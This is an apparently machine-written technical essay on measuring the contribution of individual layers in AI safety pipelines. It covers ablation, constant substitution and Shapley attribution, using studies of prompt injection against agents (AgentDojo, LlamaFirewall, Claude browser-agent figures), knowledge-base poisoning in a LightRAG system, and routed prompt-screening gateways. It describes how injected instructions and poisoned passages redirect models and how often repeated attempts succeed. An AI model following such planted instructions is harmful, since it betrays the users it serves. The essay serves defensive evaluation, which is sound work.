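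Meta's engineers used replay to test LlamaFirewall, the company's open-source guardrail for agents (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025, *LlamaFirewall*). They took public records of ten language models working through the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Each model had done the tasks once normally and once under an attack that planted instructions in the output of its tools. PromptGuard, a small classifier, scanned the messages from users and tools for known styles of attack. AlignmentCheck, an LLM judge, checked the agent's own messages for departures from the user's goal. If either flagged a successful attack, the researchers reclassified the attack as defended. If either flagged a normal run that had succeeded, they counted the task as failed.

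| Layers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard alone | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck alone | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

These four rows cover every combination of the two layers. PromptGuard lowers attack success by 10.1 percentage points on its own but by only 1.1 when AlignmentCheck is already on. AlignmentCheck lowers it by 14.7 points on its own and by 5.8 when PromptGuard is already on. The two solo reductions add up to 24.8 points, more than the 17.6% attack success rate with neither layer on. AlignmentCheck also accounts for nearly all the drop in task completion, about 4.3 points when PromptGuard is already on. The researchers warn that the attacks belong to one narrow class and that PromptGuard may do worse against a more varied set.

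Replaying old records also meant that the agents could not react. In the deployment that Chennabasappa and colleagues describe, PromptGuard drops a suspicious web page and the agent carries on without it. The agent might then finish the task from another source, or fail because it needed that page, and a stored record contains neither outcome. The scoring rule also counts a flag at any point in the record, which may include some alerts that came after the damage.

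When a layer changes what happens next, the operator has to run the pipeline again. In Maiorano's experiment, the rate limit prevented leaks by cutting off sequences of requests before the step that would have extracted the data. Stored verdicts could not have shown this, because the later requests would have had no response to examine. A new run is also needed when a layer rewrites text, an agent tries again after a denial, or an attacker adjusts to what gets blocked. If a layer determines what a later layer receives, "off" has more than one meaning, and the operator has to choose one before the new run.

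### A factorial test of three layers

Statisticians call a test of all combinations a full factorial design. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, applies this design to LightRAG, used here to answer questions about British building regulations. LightRAG retrieves passages from official documents and facts from a graph built from those documents, and a language model uses both to write an answer. The attacker adds false passages to the collection so that the system gives wrong answers, such as an incorrect width for an escape stair.

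The defence has three layers. A retrieval layer discards passages from documents not on an approved list. A graph layer corrects relations that contradict a table of verified values. A generation layer compares each answer with the evidence it cites and withholds the answer if the evidence does not confirm it. The experiment tested every combination of layers three times on 72 questions that the attacker had targeted. A refusal counts as a wrong answer in the last column of the results.

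| Layers switched on | Attack success | Refused | Answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Retrieval | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Retrieval and graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% |
| Retrieval and generation | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |
| Graph and generation | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

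On its own, the retrieval layer raises the share of correct answers by 43.5 percentage points. It adds 14.8 points when the generation layer is also on, and 9.7 when both other layers are on. Its contribution shrinks because the generation layer withholds most of the correct answers that the retrieval layer still makes possible by keeping false passages out. This is a different cause from the overlap between B and C. A leave-one-out test of the full stack would measure only the 9.7-point contribution, less than a quarter of what the retrieval layer achieves alone.

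The generation layer looks useful when judged by attack success, which it cuts from 15.7% to 4.6% when it runs alone. But it lowers the share of correct answers in every combination, most of all when added to the other two layers, where the share falls from 84.3% to 16.7%. In these runs it refused only because it failed to confirm an answer, never because it found a contradiction between the answer and its evidence. It refused about as often on the 78 questions that the attacker had not targeted as on the targeted ones. Accuracy on the untargeted questions fell from 89.7% with no defence to 15.4% with the generation layer alone.

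The thesis concludes that nobody can isolate each layer's contribution because the layers interact too strongly. That is right if a contribution has to be a single number. The table still supports keeping the retrieval layer and removing or repairing the generation layer. The evidence covers one system, one language model and 72 questions, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other pipelines.

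Random variation between runs is a separate difficulty. The graph layer's four effects range from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.8. In three identical runs of the undefended system, the share of correct answers ranged more widely, from 38.9% to 47.2%. Someone who ran each configuration once could have mistaken a random difference of eight points for a layer's contribution.

### How precise the difference is

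Even when every check is deterministic, the result depends on which inputs are in the test set. B has 10 unique catches among 1,000 harmful inputs, but another 1,000 from the same traffic would give a somewhat different number. If unique catches are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The exact 95% interval for the average number of unique catches runs from the average at which 10 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time to the average at which 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 10 catches, that is about 4.8 to 18.4, so B's true rate of unique catches could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8% of harmful inputs.

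The interval for C's 40 unique catches runs from about 28.6 to 54.5. It doesn't overlap B's, so the operator can be fairly confident that removing C would lose more catches than removing B. The order of A and C is less certain. They have 100 unique catches between them, 60 of which are A's, and tossing a fair coin 100 times would give a split at least that uneven nearly 6% of the time.

Pairing the runs, by using the same inputs in both, makes these estimates much more precise. Suppose the operator had instead tested the full pipeline on one sample of 1,000 harmful inputs and the pipeline without B on another, with 900 and 890 catches respectively. The difference would still be one percentage point, but its 95% interval would run from about −1.7 to +3.7 points, so the operator could not tell whether B helped. In the paired runs, 990 inputs have the same outcome both times, so only the other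 10 contribute to the difference.

When a layer can change outcomes in both directions, researchers often use the exact McNemar test. They set aside the cases where the two runs agree and calculate how often a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. In the LightRAG experiment, the full defence changed the attack's outcome on 11 of the 72 questions, each time in the defence's favour. The chance of 11 heads in a row is 1 in 2,048, so the result is unlikely to be luck. This is evidence that attacks succeeded less often with the defence, but the system achieved that largely by refusing to answer.

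A layer that shows no unique catches in a test may still make some in use. If a layer uniquely catches a share p of harmful inputs, the chance of seeing no unique catches in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero unique catches in 1,000 cases is therefore compatible with a rate of about 0.3%. In a service that receives a million harmful inputs a year, removing that layer could add 3,000 leaks a year. With very small samples, the limit is too loose to be much use. In the email study by Boggs and colleagues, ten people received the message from each cluster, and no clicks from ten people is compatible with a click rate of up to about 26%.

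These calculations treat each case as independent evidence. If B's 10 unique catches are rewordings of one attack, they are closer to one observation than to ten, and the operator should count families of attacks instead, as Boggs and colleagues did with their clusters. Repeating the same cases adds no independent evidence. Maiorano ran each of the four servers ten times and got identical counts every time, which showed only that the test was deterministic. Maiorano then tested 300 paraphrases of the attack templates. The phrase filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for attempts to extract the system prompt, while the budget controls showed no drop once the analysis allowed for the rate limit. The original probes had therefore overstated the filter's contribution against an attacker who rewords requests.

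### System cards and newer models

AI companies now publish a coarse form of ablation in their system cards, giving results for a model with and without its safeguards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.8, from the system card of May 2026. When the model ran as a browser agent with extended reasoning on, 31.5% of prompt injection attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. With extended reasoning off and safeguards on, no attempt succeeded in the 129 test environments, though attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar environments.

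The comparison switches off all the safeguards at once. It is good evidence that the safeguards matter as a group, but the 31 points could come mostly from one layer, or from two layers that would each have been enough alone.

The difference also depends on how many times the attacker may try. The earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers attacks on a model operating a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, an attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Even a low success rate per attempt can give a persistent attacker a good chance of succeeding. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63%. Real successes probably cluster in a few weak environments, which would make the true figure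 lower.

Anthropic has also compared two generations of safeguards for its Chrome extension on four models. The figures are attack success rates, each based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

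Anthropic used an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment, so the attacks may have differed with and without the safeguards. This design loses the case-by-case comparison that a fixed test set allows, but its attacker responds to the defence, as a real one would.

The same improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate by 11.8 percentage points with Sonnet 4 but only 6.6 with Opus 4.5. They stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded against each model, but Opus 4.5 left fewer to stop. The trend has continued with later models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. A further safeguard could therefore lower the rate by at most 5.5 points with Opus 4.8 and 2 points with Opus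 5.

A new model version can erase a component's contribution. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ablation to test a pipeline of language models that, rather than filtering for safety, turns written access policies into formal rules. With an older version of DeepSeek, removing the component that retrieves background information lowered accuracy by 62.4 percentage points on one set of documents and by 20.4 on another. With the current version, removing it made no measurable difference on any of the three sets tested.

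Habib and colleagues suggest that the newer model already contains the knowledge that retrieval used to supply. That would explain why accuracy without retrieval rose from 18.4% to 58.5% on the first set of documents, but not why accuracy with retrieval fell from 80.8% to 58.5%. The newer model may also have become worse at using what it retrieved. Either way, the ablation on the old version would have misled anyone who relied on it after the change. The final stages of the pipeline, which combine several models and refine the result, improved accuracy under both versions, but nobody could have known in advance that their contribution would last and retrieval's would not.

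## What "off" means when one layer chooses what the next one sees

When every check runs on every input, an operator can switch one off and the others will still examine its cases. When the pipeline routes only certain cases to a layer and acts on its verdicts, an operator who switches that layer off must also decide what happens to those cases.

Suppose the operator of the invented pipeline rearranges the checks to reduce false blocks. The rules (A) still block whatever they flag. The classifier (B) no longer blocks anything itself, but sends the inputs it flags to the LLM judge (C), which blocks or releases them. Everything else goes through. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that A flags all 60 of the harmless inputs that set off two or more checks. C then receives 1,260 inputs, of which 410 are harmful and 850 harmless. It blocks 400 of the harmful inputs and releases the other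 10, along with all 850 harmless ones. The operator now switches C off:

| Setting of C | Leaks | False blocks | Decisions changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On | 150 | 100 | – |
| Off, and its cases pass | 550 | 100 | 400 |
| Off, and the pipeline blocks its cases | 140 | 950 | 860 |

If C's cases pass when C is off, C appears to contribute 400 catches. If the pipeline blocks them, C appears to lose 10 catches and prevent 850 false blocks. A third option is to send C's cases to a fallback, such as a keyword filter or a human reviewer. The ablation then compares C with the fallback, so the result depends on how good the fallback is.

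Deleting a routed layer removes its verdicts and two rules that exist only because the layer does. The routing rule selects the layer's cases, and the other rule determines what happens to cases the layer leaves undecided, for instance by blocking them. If either rule affects the pipeline's results, a deletion test counts that effect as part of what the layer's verdicts contribute.

*OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) describes a security system for agents in which "off" means a fallback. Its scanner applies simple text rules and can then consult a language model about cases the rules do not settle. No model was available in the default test run, so the scanner fell back on the rules for 22 of 30 cases. It classified 15 of the 30 correctly, the same number as the rules alone. With prewritten verdicts in place of a model's, it got 26 right. This gain of 11 is over the text rules, not over a system with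 no scanner, and it does not show how much a real model would add because the verdicts came with the test cases.

The removed layer can also be the router. In *ADR* (2026), a detection system for AI agents that Uber runs on staff computers, a triage model clears sessions that look harmless and passes the rest to a slower model for investigation. Removing triage sends every session to the slower model. On a test set with 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks, this raised the share of attacks detected from 66.7% to 80.5%, but it also increased false alarms from zero to two and raised the cost per task by 29%. The published rates for the run without triage fit 33 catches out of 41 attacks, so one attack seems to be missing from that run. Even so, triage evidently clears some attacks that the slower model would catch. A table that listed only catches would give triage a negative contribution, although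 its purpose is to save money and avoid false alarms.

### Four operations

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion, Substitution, Repair and Transplant*, separate four operations that researchers often group together as ablation.

| Operation | What the researcher changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Switches the layer off and sends its cases elsewhere | What do the layer and its rules do together? |
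| Constant substitution | Keeps the layer and its rules, but fixes every verdict at "harmful" or "harmless" | How much do the layer's verdicts matter? |
| Repair | Corrects a fault in the layer | Does the pipeline improve when the layer does? |
| Transplant | Puts a stronger model in the layer's place | Would a better model help in this position? |

In the rearranged version of the invented pipeline, deletion and constant substitution give the same results. Fixing C's verdict at "harmless" releases its cases, and fixing it at "harmful" blocks them. The results differ when the pipeline does not act on the verdict alone, for example when it releases a case only if other evidence supports the verdict.

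Constant substitution is also used in research on the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers often estimate how much a component matters by setting its output to zero. This removes the component's information, but it can also give the rest of the network misleading input, which makes the component look more important than it is. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses whichever constant leaves the network performing best. A safety layer that returns one of two verdicts has only two constants to try.

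### The BARBICAN experiments

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş applied all four operations to BARBICAN, the gateway their own group built to screen prompts before a language model calls external tools. They had access to the source code and its history, which an outside evaluator would have lacked, but they also chose which tests to run on their own system. They have released a record of each prompt's path through the gateway, so others can recalculate the results. They are withholding the code and test prompts until a thesis is finished.

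BARBICAN first applies fixed rules and a semantic layer, which scores how closely a prompt resembles stored examples. Prompts that these stages neither clear nor block go to review, where a small classifier judges them. A "harmful" verdict always blocks the prompt, while a "harmless" verdict releases it only if several other conditions hold. With human review switched off, as it was in these tests, the gateway blocks any prompt still in review unless the remaining evidence against it is weak. If the evidence is weak, the gateway grants "limited" permission, which the code treats exactly like full permission.

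The unmodified gateway blocked 10,084 of the 12,500 malicious prompts in the test set (80.67%) and 520 of the 12,500 benign ones (4.16%). Its decisions matched an earlier recorded evaluation on every prompt and were the same in two further repetitions, so differences between runs are not random variation.

The result of deleting the classifier depends on what "off" means. Letting its 7,453 cases pass changed 674 decisions. Blocking them all would change only 12, because the unmodified gateway already blocks the rest.

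An ordinary ablation table would probably report the first figure, since the gateway's own off switch lets the cases pass. Those 674 changes are 673 lost catches and one avoided false block. Once the prompts count as allowed, they leave review, and the rule that blocks undecided prompts no longer applies to them. A later step re-examines allowed prompts for signs of risk and blocks 6,767 of the 7,453 again. The other 686 get through, including the 12 that the unmodified gateway also releases.

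Constant substitution leaves the prompts in review, so it isolates the classifier's verdicts:

| Change to the classifier | Decisions changed | Corrected | Made wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deleted, and its cases pass | 674 | 1 | 673 |
| Verdict fixed at "harmful" | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdict fixed at "harmless" | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Repaired | 55 | 7 | 48 |
| Replaced with a stronger model | 16 | 12 | 4 |

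The two constants changed decisions on different prompts, so together they changed 152 decisions, or 0.6% of the total. Deletion changed nearly five times as many decisions as fixing the verdict at "harmless", although the classifier gave no "harmful" verdicts in either run. The difference comes from the rules that deletion switched off. Fixing the verdict at "harmful" outperformed the classifier by 12 decisions and cut the average time per prompt from 89.8 to 34.5 milliseconds.

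The size of the deletion effect also depends on how the evaluator scores a limited permission. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş counted it as a release because BARBICAN treats it that way. If a deployment blocked those prompts instead, letting the classifier's cases pass would change none of the decisions, and the two constants together would change 12 decisions. The classifier has little influence under either scoring, but the figure of 674 applies only when a limited permission counts as a release.

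### Why no classifier could help in that position

The constant runs also set an upper limit on what any classifier could have achieved there. The argument has three steps.

1. A "harmful" verdict always ends in a block. Compared with a constant "harmful", a classifier can therefore make a difference only by calling a prompt harmless.
2. A "harmless" verdict makes a difference only if the gateway then releases the prompt. When the verdict was "harmless" for every prompt, the gateway released 152 of the 7,453.
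3. Releasing a prompt improves the result only if the prompt is benign. All 152 were malicious.

Even a perfect classifier could therefore only have matched the constant on this test set. It would have labeled all 152 prompts harmful, and its correct "harmless" verdicts on other prompts would have released nothing. A worse classifier could have released up to 152 attacks.

A looser version of the limit can be calculated from the mix of cases alone. If a routed layer receives *N* cases and a share *p* of them are harmful, it can beat a constant "harmful" verdict on at most (1 − *p*)*N* cases, because the constant verdict is wrong only on the harmless ones. In BARBICAN, *p* was 96.82%, which left 237 benign prompts. The release conditions lowered the limit to zero. Both versions assume that the verdict on one prompt does not affect how the gateway handles others.

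The release conditions can prevent a layer's correct decisions from affecting the outcome even when the layer sees a good mix of malicious and benign prompts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tested BARBICAN on prompts drawn directly from public collections. Of the real attacks and ordinary requests that reached the classifier's position, 43.65% were malicious. A stronger classifier placed there correctly classified 114 benign prompts as harmless, but the gateway blocked all 114.

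### Repairing and replacing the classifier

The classifier had been broken throughout the recorded evaluation. Its tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, had a setting meant for a different family of models, so it inserted unknown-word markers between the words. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one, was 0.392 over the whole test set, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

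Correcting the setting raised the AUC to 0.855, but the gateway's catch rate fell slightly, from 80.67% to 80.34%. The repaired classifier labelled 2,747 of its cases harmless, up from 1,342. Because nearly everything it received was malicious, 93.3% of those labels were wrong. The gateway did not act on most of the wrong labels, but it released 53 malicious prompts, up from 12. The repaired classifier also labelled many more benign prompts correctly, but none of those labels led to a release.

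The repaired classifier was still fairly weak on the cases it received, with an AUC of 0.789. To see whether a better one would help, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced it with Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which scored 0.916 on the same cases. Only 16 decisions changed. The gateway newly released four prompts, all of them attacks. It released none of the 202 benign prompts that Prompt Guard 2 correctly classified as harmless.

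The same model had much more influence earlier in the pipeline. When it supplied the semantic layer's scores, it changed 1,015 decisions, because those scores determine which prompts go to review and are also used in later decisions. The catch rate rose from 80.67% to 81.31%, and the false block rate fell from 4.16% to 3.69%. On the prompts drawn directly from public collections, the catch rate rose from 31.2% to 45.4%.

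Changing the semantic layer also changed how a model in the classifier's position could affect decisions. When Prompt Guard 2 was already supplying the semantic scores, putting it in the classifier's position too changed 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse. The new scores met the conditions for releasing a prompt more often, so the gateway acted on "harmless" verdicts it would previously have ignored. A developer who upgraded the semantic layer would therefore have to run the constants again before relying on the earlier limit.

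Running the gateway on a second computer provided an accidental test. Small differences in calculation reversed 166 of the classifier's verdicts but changed only two of the 25,000 final decisions.

### Where the catches came from

The classifier's verdicts explained few of BARBICAN's catches, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş looked for the source of the rest. The largest single contributor was the step that re-examines allowed prompts, a step the gateway's design documents do not mention. Removing it lost 1,146 catches and avoided 75 false blocks.

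For this step, deletion and substitution support the same conclusion. The step receives 15,605 prompts, of which 22.75% are malicious, and blocks 1,221, of which 93.86% are malicious. Blocking the same number at random would catch about 278 attacks instead of 1,146, while blocking all 15,605 would stop every benign prompt in the test set. Neither passing everything nor blocking everything comes close to the step's own verdicts, because the step has to pick out a harmful minority.

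A group of handwritten policy rules contributed another 937 catches, but four of the five rules never matched a prompt from any public collection. Those four matched formatting that the project's own prompt generator produces. The generator wrote 82% of the test set, and its prompts were so distinctive that a simple model could classify 96.7% of the test set correctly from the first word alone. Deleting the rules correctly measured their contribution on this benchmark, but most of that contribution would probably disappear with other attackers.

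BARBICAN's overall results were much worse on prompts drawn directly from public collections, where it caught 31.2% of the attacks and blocked 18.0% of the ordinary requests. Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 78.2% and blocked 16.9%. The experiments are strong evidence of how this gateway responds to changes in its layers, but much weaker evidence of how any layer would perform in use.

### A second routed pipeline

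The group's earlier gateway, CASCADE, had a similar imbalance. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined its decisions on 5,000 inputs. Rules and a semantic layer could refer an input to a human, and a local language model then reviewed 1,628 of the 3,424 referrals. The model turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 1,443 of them correctly. This made a large difference if only blocks count as catches, but none if referrals count too.

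A constant "harmful" verdict would have done about as well as the model, because 92.94% of the inputs the model reviewed were malicious. It would also have blocked the 136 inputs that the model didn't block, of which 70 were malicious and 66 benign. This would have shortened the queue for human reviewers by 1,628 cases, compared with 1,492 for the model, with almost the same number of mistakes overall.

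One of CASCADE's ablations mistakenly used two versions of the rules. It compared the rules alone with the full pipeline, which caught 1,173 more attacks, but the test scripts loaded a different version for each run. The standalone version flagged 2,216 inputs and the version inside the pipeline flagged 3,707, so the extra catches cannot be credited to the semantic layer. The mistake was visible because the pipeline logged each layer's verdict, even when that verdict did not settle the outcome.

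Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured only two routed gateways, BARBICAN and CASCADE, so it remains open how often routing leaves a layer with so little to do. When a layer's traffic is balanced, giving every case the same verdict is wrong about half the time, so a competent classifier can do better if the pipeline acts on its verdicts. C can also do better in the rearranged invented pipeline, where about a third of its cases are harmful. It makes 10 mistakes on its 1,260 cases, while always answering "harmless" would produce 410 and always answering "harmful" would produce 850.

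### An automated test

BARBICAN's accuracy figures did not reveal that its classifier was broken, because they barely depended on the classifier. They would have stayed almost the same if it had failed in some other way. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş point out that constant substitution exposes this lack of influence. The test can be automated. In its simplest form, it runs a fixed set of cases with the layer's verdict set first to "harmful" and then to "harmless", and alerts the developer if hardly any decisions change.

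The test measures the influence of the classifier's verdict but reveals little about its accuracy. With the verdict fixed at "harmful", BARBICAN caught 10,096 attacks both before and after the repair. With the verdict fixed at "harmless", it caught 9,944 before and 9,945 after. These runs replaced the classifier's own verdicts with constants, so they could not show whether the classifier was broken. Comparing the tokenizer's output on a few sample texts with the output used in training would have found the fault with little work.

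A layer can also pass the test because its influence is large but harmful. Prompt Guard 2, used as the classifier, did this once it also supplied the semantic scores. Comparing the layer's real verdicts with the better of the two constants would reveal the problem, if the labels are correct and the test cases resemble real traffic.

The test also does not detect answers that have leaked into the pipeline. BARBICAN's memory of known attacks once contained 413 entries copied from the evaluation set, and a benchmark run at that time recorded a catch rate of 86.89%. The developers found the entries by checking the memory against that set, and removed them before the evaluation described here.

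Forcing a step to always return the same verdict can have side effects. BARBICAN lowers its thresholds for a user once the gateway has refused more than 62.5% of that user's requests, and the benchmark sends every prompt as the same user. When the researchers made the re-examination step block everything, this rule took effect before the first measured prompt. The number of prompts reaching the classifier doubled to 14,944, and 13,934 final decisions changed. That run measured the step together with everything its verdicts influenced, so the researchers recalculated the step's own effect from stored records.

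### What to report, and what developers report now

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing the share of harmful cases among those a routed layer receives, so that readers can see how much the layer could improve on a constant verdict. They also recommend that every result from deleting a layer appear beside the result from replacing it with a constant verdict. Finally, they want developers to explain how the pipeline enforces verdicts and handles undecided cases, including which outcomes count as blocks. For a deletion, developers should say whether the layer's cases pass, stop or go to a fallback. In BARBICAN, the result ranges from 12 to 674 depending on this choice alone.

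Their survey of 19 layered defences suggests that developers rarely provide this information. Most of the 19 were tested by removing or isolating components, but none by replacing a component with a constant. Only *ADR* states where a removed stage's inputs go. The omission matters most for the seven defences that route cases from one layer to another. It matters less when every stage receives all the inputs, because deleting a stage then correctly measures its unique catches.

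The 19 are not a random sample. Even if they were, finding no constant substitutions among them would be consistent with up to about 15% of such defences using the method. The survey also covers only what developers published, and some may have run constant substitutions without reporting them.

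## Dividing credit among overlapping layers

In the original invented pipeline, where any flag leads to a block, leave-one-out ablation credits only 110 of the 900 catches to individual checks. An operator who wants to divide all 900 among the checks, perhaps to compare what each team achieves with its budget, needs a rule for sharing them.

The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for games in which players gain by working together. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. In a safety pipeline, the layers are the players, and the worth of a set of layers is the number of harmful inputs it stops.

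### Averaging over every order

Three checks can join a pipeline in six different orders. The number of catches A adds depends on which checks have joined before it:

| Order of joining | Catches A adds |
|---|---:|
| A, B, C | 450 |
| A, C, B | 450 |
| B, A, C | 110 |
| C, A, B | 100 |
| B, C, A | 60 |
| C, B, A | 60 |
| **Average** | **205** |

A's Shapley value is the average, 205 catches. The same calculation gives 330 for B and 365 for C, and the three values add up to 900.

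The general formula groups together the orders in which the same layers come before layer *i*:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

*n* is the number of layers, and *v(S)* is the number of catches made by a set of layers *S*. The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out layer *i*, and *s* is the number of layers in that set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the layers in *S* come before *i*. With three layers, this share is 1/3 when *i* comes first or last and 1/6 for each of the two ways *i* can come second. For A, this gives 450/3 + 110/6 + 100/6 + 60/3 = 205.

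Banks have a similar problem when several models together produce a bad forecast. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, give the example of a company that expects to sell 16 units at $2 but sells 10 at $1, so its forecast is $22 too high. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the error to price and $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first attributes $10 to price and $12 to volume. The $6 difference arises only because both predictions were wrong, and it is all attributed to whichever one the analyst corrects first. Averaging the two orders splits it equally, which leaves $13 for price and $9 for volume.

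### Sharing each catch equally

When any flag leads to a block, there is a much quicker way to calculate the Shapley value. Take one harmful input that *k* checks would flag. In any order of joining, the first of those *k* checks to join gets the credit, because the pipeline already stops the input when the others arrive. Each of the *k* checks is equally likely to be first, so each receives 1/*k* of the catch on average. Adding up these fractions over all inputs gives the full result:

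| Check | Flagged alone | Shared with one other | Shared by all three | Shapley value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 40/2 + 50/2 | 300/3 | 205 |
| B | 10 | 40/2 + 400/2 | 300/3 | 330 |
| C | 40 | 50/2 + 400/2 | 300/3 | 365 |

An operator with a complete record of verdicts can therefore calculate the shares without switching anything off.

The shortcut can fail if the pipeline counts votes. If it blocked an input only after at least two flags, the 110 inputs that only one check flags would get through, and no check should get credit for them. An equal split would still be right for the other 790, but only if every flag counted the same. If C's flag counted twice, C could block an input alone, while A and B would both have to flag it. For the 300 inputs that all three flag, C's share would then rise from 100 to 200, and A and B would get 50 each.

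The shortcut also fails when one check routes cases to another. In the rearranged pipeline, A blocks what it flags, and B selects cases for C to judge. That pipeline stops 850 harmful inputs, and sharing each one equally among the checks that would flag it credits C with 325. C's actual Shapley value depends on whether, when C is off, the pipeline passes or blocks the cases B selects. The value is 250 if it passes them. It is about −12 if it blocks them, because C can then affect the number of catches only by releasing harmful inputs that B selected.

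Researchers who use Shapley values to explain a model's predictions face the same choice. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that the value has no meaning until someone defines what it means for an input to be absent. One option is to set absent inputs to zero. In their example, gender's share of the prediction for a man is then zero if the model codes men as 0 but −10 if it codes men as 1, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

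The shortcut also fails when a layer changes what later layers examine. In the LightRAG experiment, the retrieval layer removes passages before the language model writes its answer, so there is no fixed list of flags to divide among the layers. The full formula still works because the experiment tested all eight combinations of layers. Together, the layers lowered the share of correct answers by about 25 percentage points. The Shapley values are +26.8 points for retrieval, +0.2 for the graph layer and −52.4 for the generation layer.

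### Why this average, and what it costs

An investment firm may want to know how much of a portfolio's return came from each part of its strategy. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, set four conditions for a good answer:

- The shares and the baseline add up to the actual result.
- The baseline is the result with every feature off.
- Relabelling the features does not change their shares, so two features with the same effect receive the same share.
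- If a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every combination, its share does not fall.

They cite a 1985 proof by H. P. Young that only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. Solo catches and leave-one-out losses fail the first, and first-catch counts fail the third because they depend on the order of the checks.

These failures can be large. Moehle and colleagues simulated an investment strategy with seven features, including five return forecasts and a limit on risk. The portfolio's risk was 2.0%. When each feature was tested alone, the baseline's risk plus the features' measured effects came to 14.7%, because any forecast on its own led to large bets. When one feature was left out at a time, the total was −1.0%, because the risk limit held risk down whichever forecast was missing. The limit got no credit for reducing risk when tested alone, because the baseline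 portfolio had almost none. A safety layer that matters only when another component takes risks would have the same problem.

The disadvantage of the Shapley value is that it requires testing all 2ⁿ combinations of n layers. For more than about ten features, Moehle and colleagues recommend sampling. The evaluator adds the layers one at a time in a random order and records what each contributes, then repeats this with other orders and averages the results. If the evaluator stores and reuses results, 100 orders of 20 layers need at most 1,742 configurations instead of 1,048,576. With ten layers, they need at most 612 instead of 1,024.

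The shares from each sampled order add up to the full result, so the averaged shares do too, but each average is only an estimate. If an evaluator sampled 100 orders of the invented pipeline, the standard error of A's 205-catch share would be about 17 catches. Moehle and colleagues also propose sampling individual additions instead of whole orders. In their ten-feature test, this gave smaller errors for the same number of configurations, but the shares add up exactly only after rescaling.

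### A fair share is not the effect of removal

B receives credit for 330 catches, but removing it loses only 10. Most of the difference comes from the orders in which B joins first, where it adds 750 catches. Those orders have a weight of one third, so they account for 250 of the 330. They are irrelevant to an operator deciding whether to keep B alongside A and C, who has no plan to run B alone.

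Using Shapley values to decide which check to remove would lead to the wrong choice. A has the smallest value, but removing it loses 60 catches, more than removing either of the others.

Duplicating a layer can also inflate its credit. Suppose the operator installs a second, identical copy of B. The pipeline still catches 900 inputs, and removing either copy would lose no catches. Yet each copy receives about 227 credits, so B's total rises from 330 to about 453, while A's share falls from 205 to 173 and C's from 365 to 273. If budgets depended on these shares, B's team could gain by splitting its classifier into two overlapping ones.

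The sign of a share can also mislead. A share is an average, so a feature with a negative share doesn't necessarily do harm in the combination now in use. Moehle and colleagues suggest that a firm might consider dropping features with a negative share of profit, but in their simulation, taking taxes into account increased trading when it was the only feature on and reduced trading when the others were on too.

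Shapley values are better suited to totals that someone has to divide, such as a shared bill. The operator can divide each outcome separately, as Moehle and colleagues do for return, risk, tax and turnover. In the invented pipeline, B gets credit for 330 catches, but its share of the 1,100 false blocks is between 850 and 880. The exact share depends on which checks flag the 60 harmless inputs that set off two or more.

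### Measuring the overlap between two layers

A Shapley value also doesn't show why two layers share credit. Moehle and colleagues describe two features that achieve nothing separately but a great deal together, and two features that do the same job. The features share the credit equally in both cases. Yet removing one feature loses the whole benefit only in the first case, because in the second the remaining feature still does the whole job.

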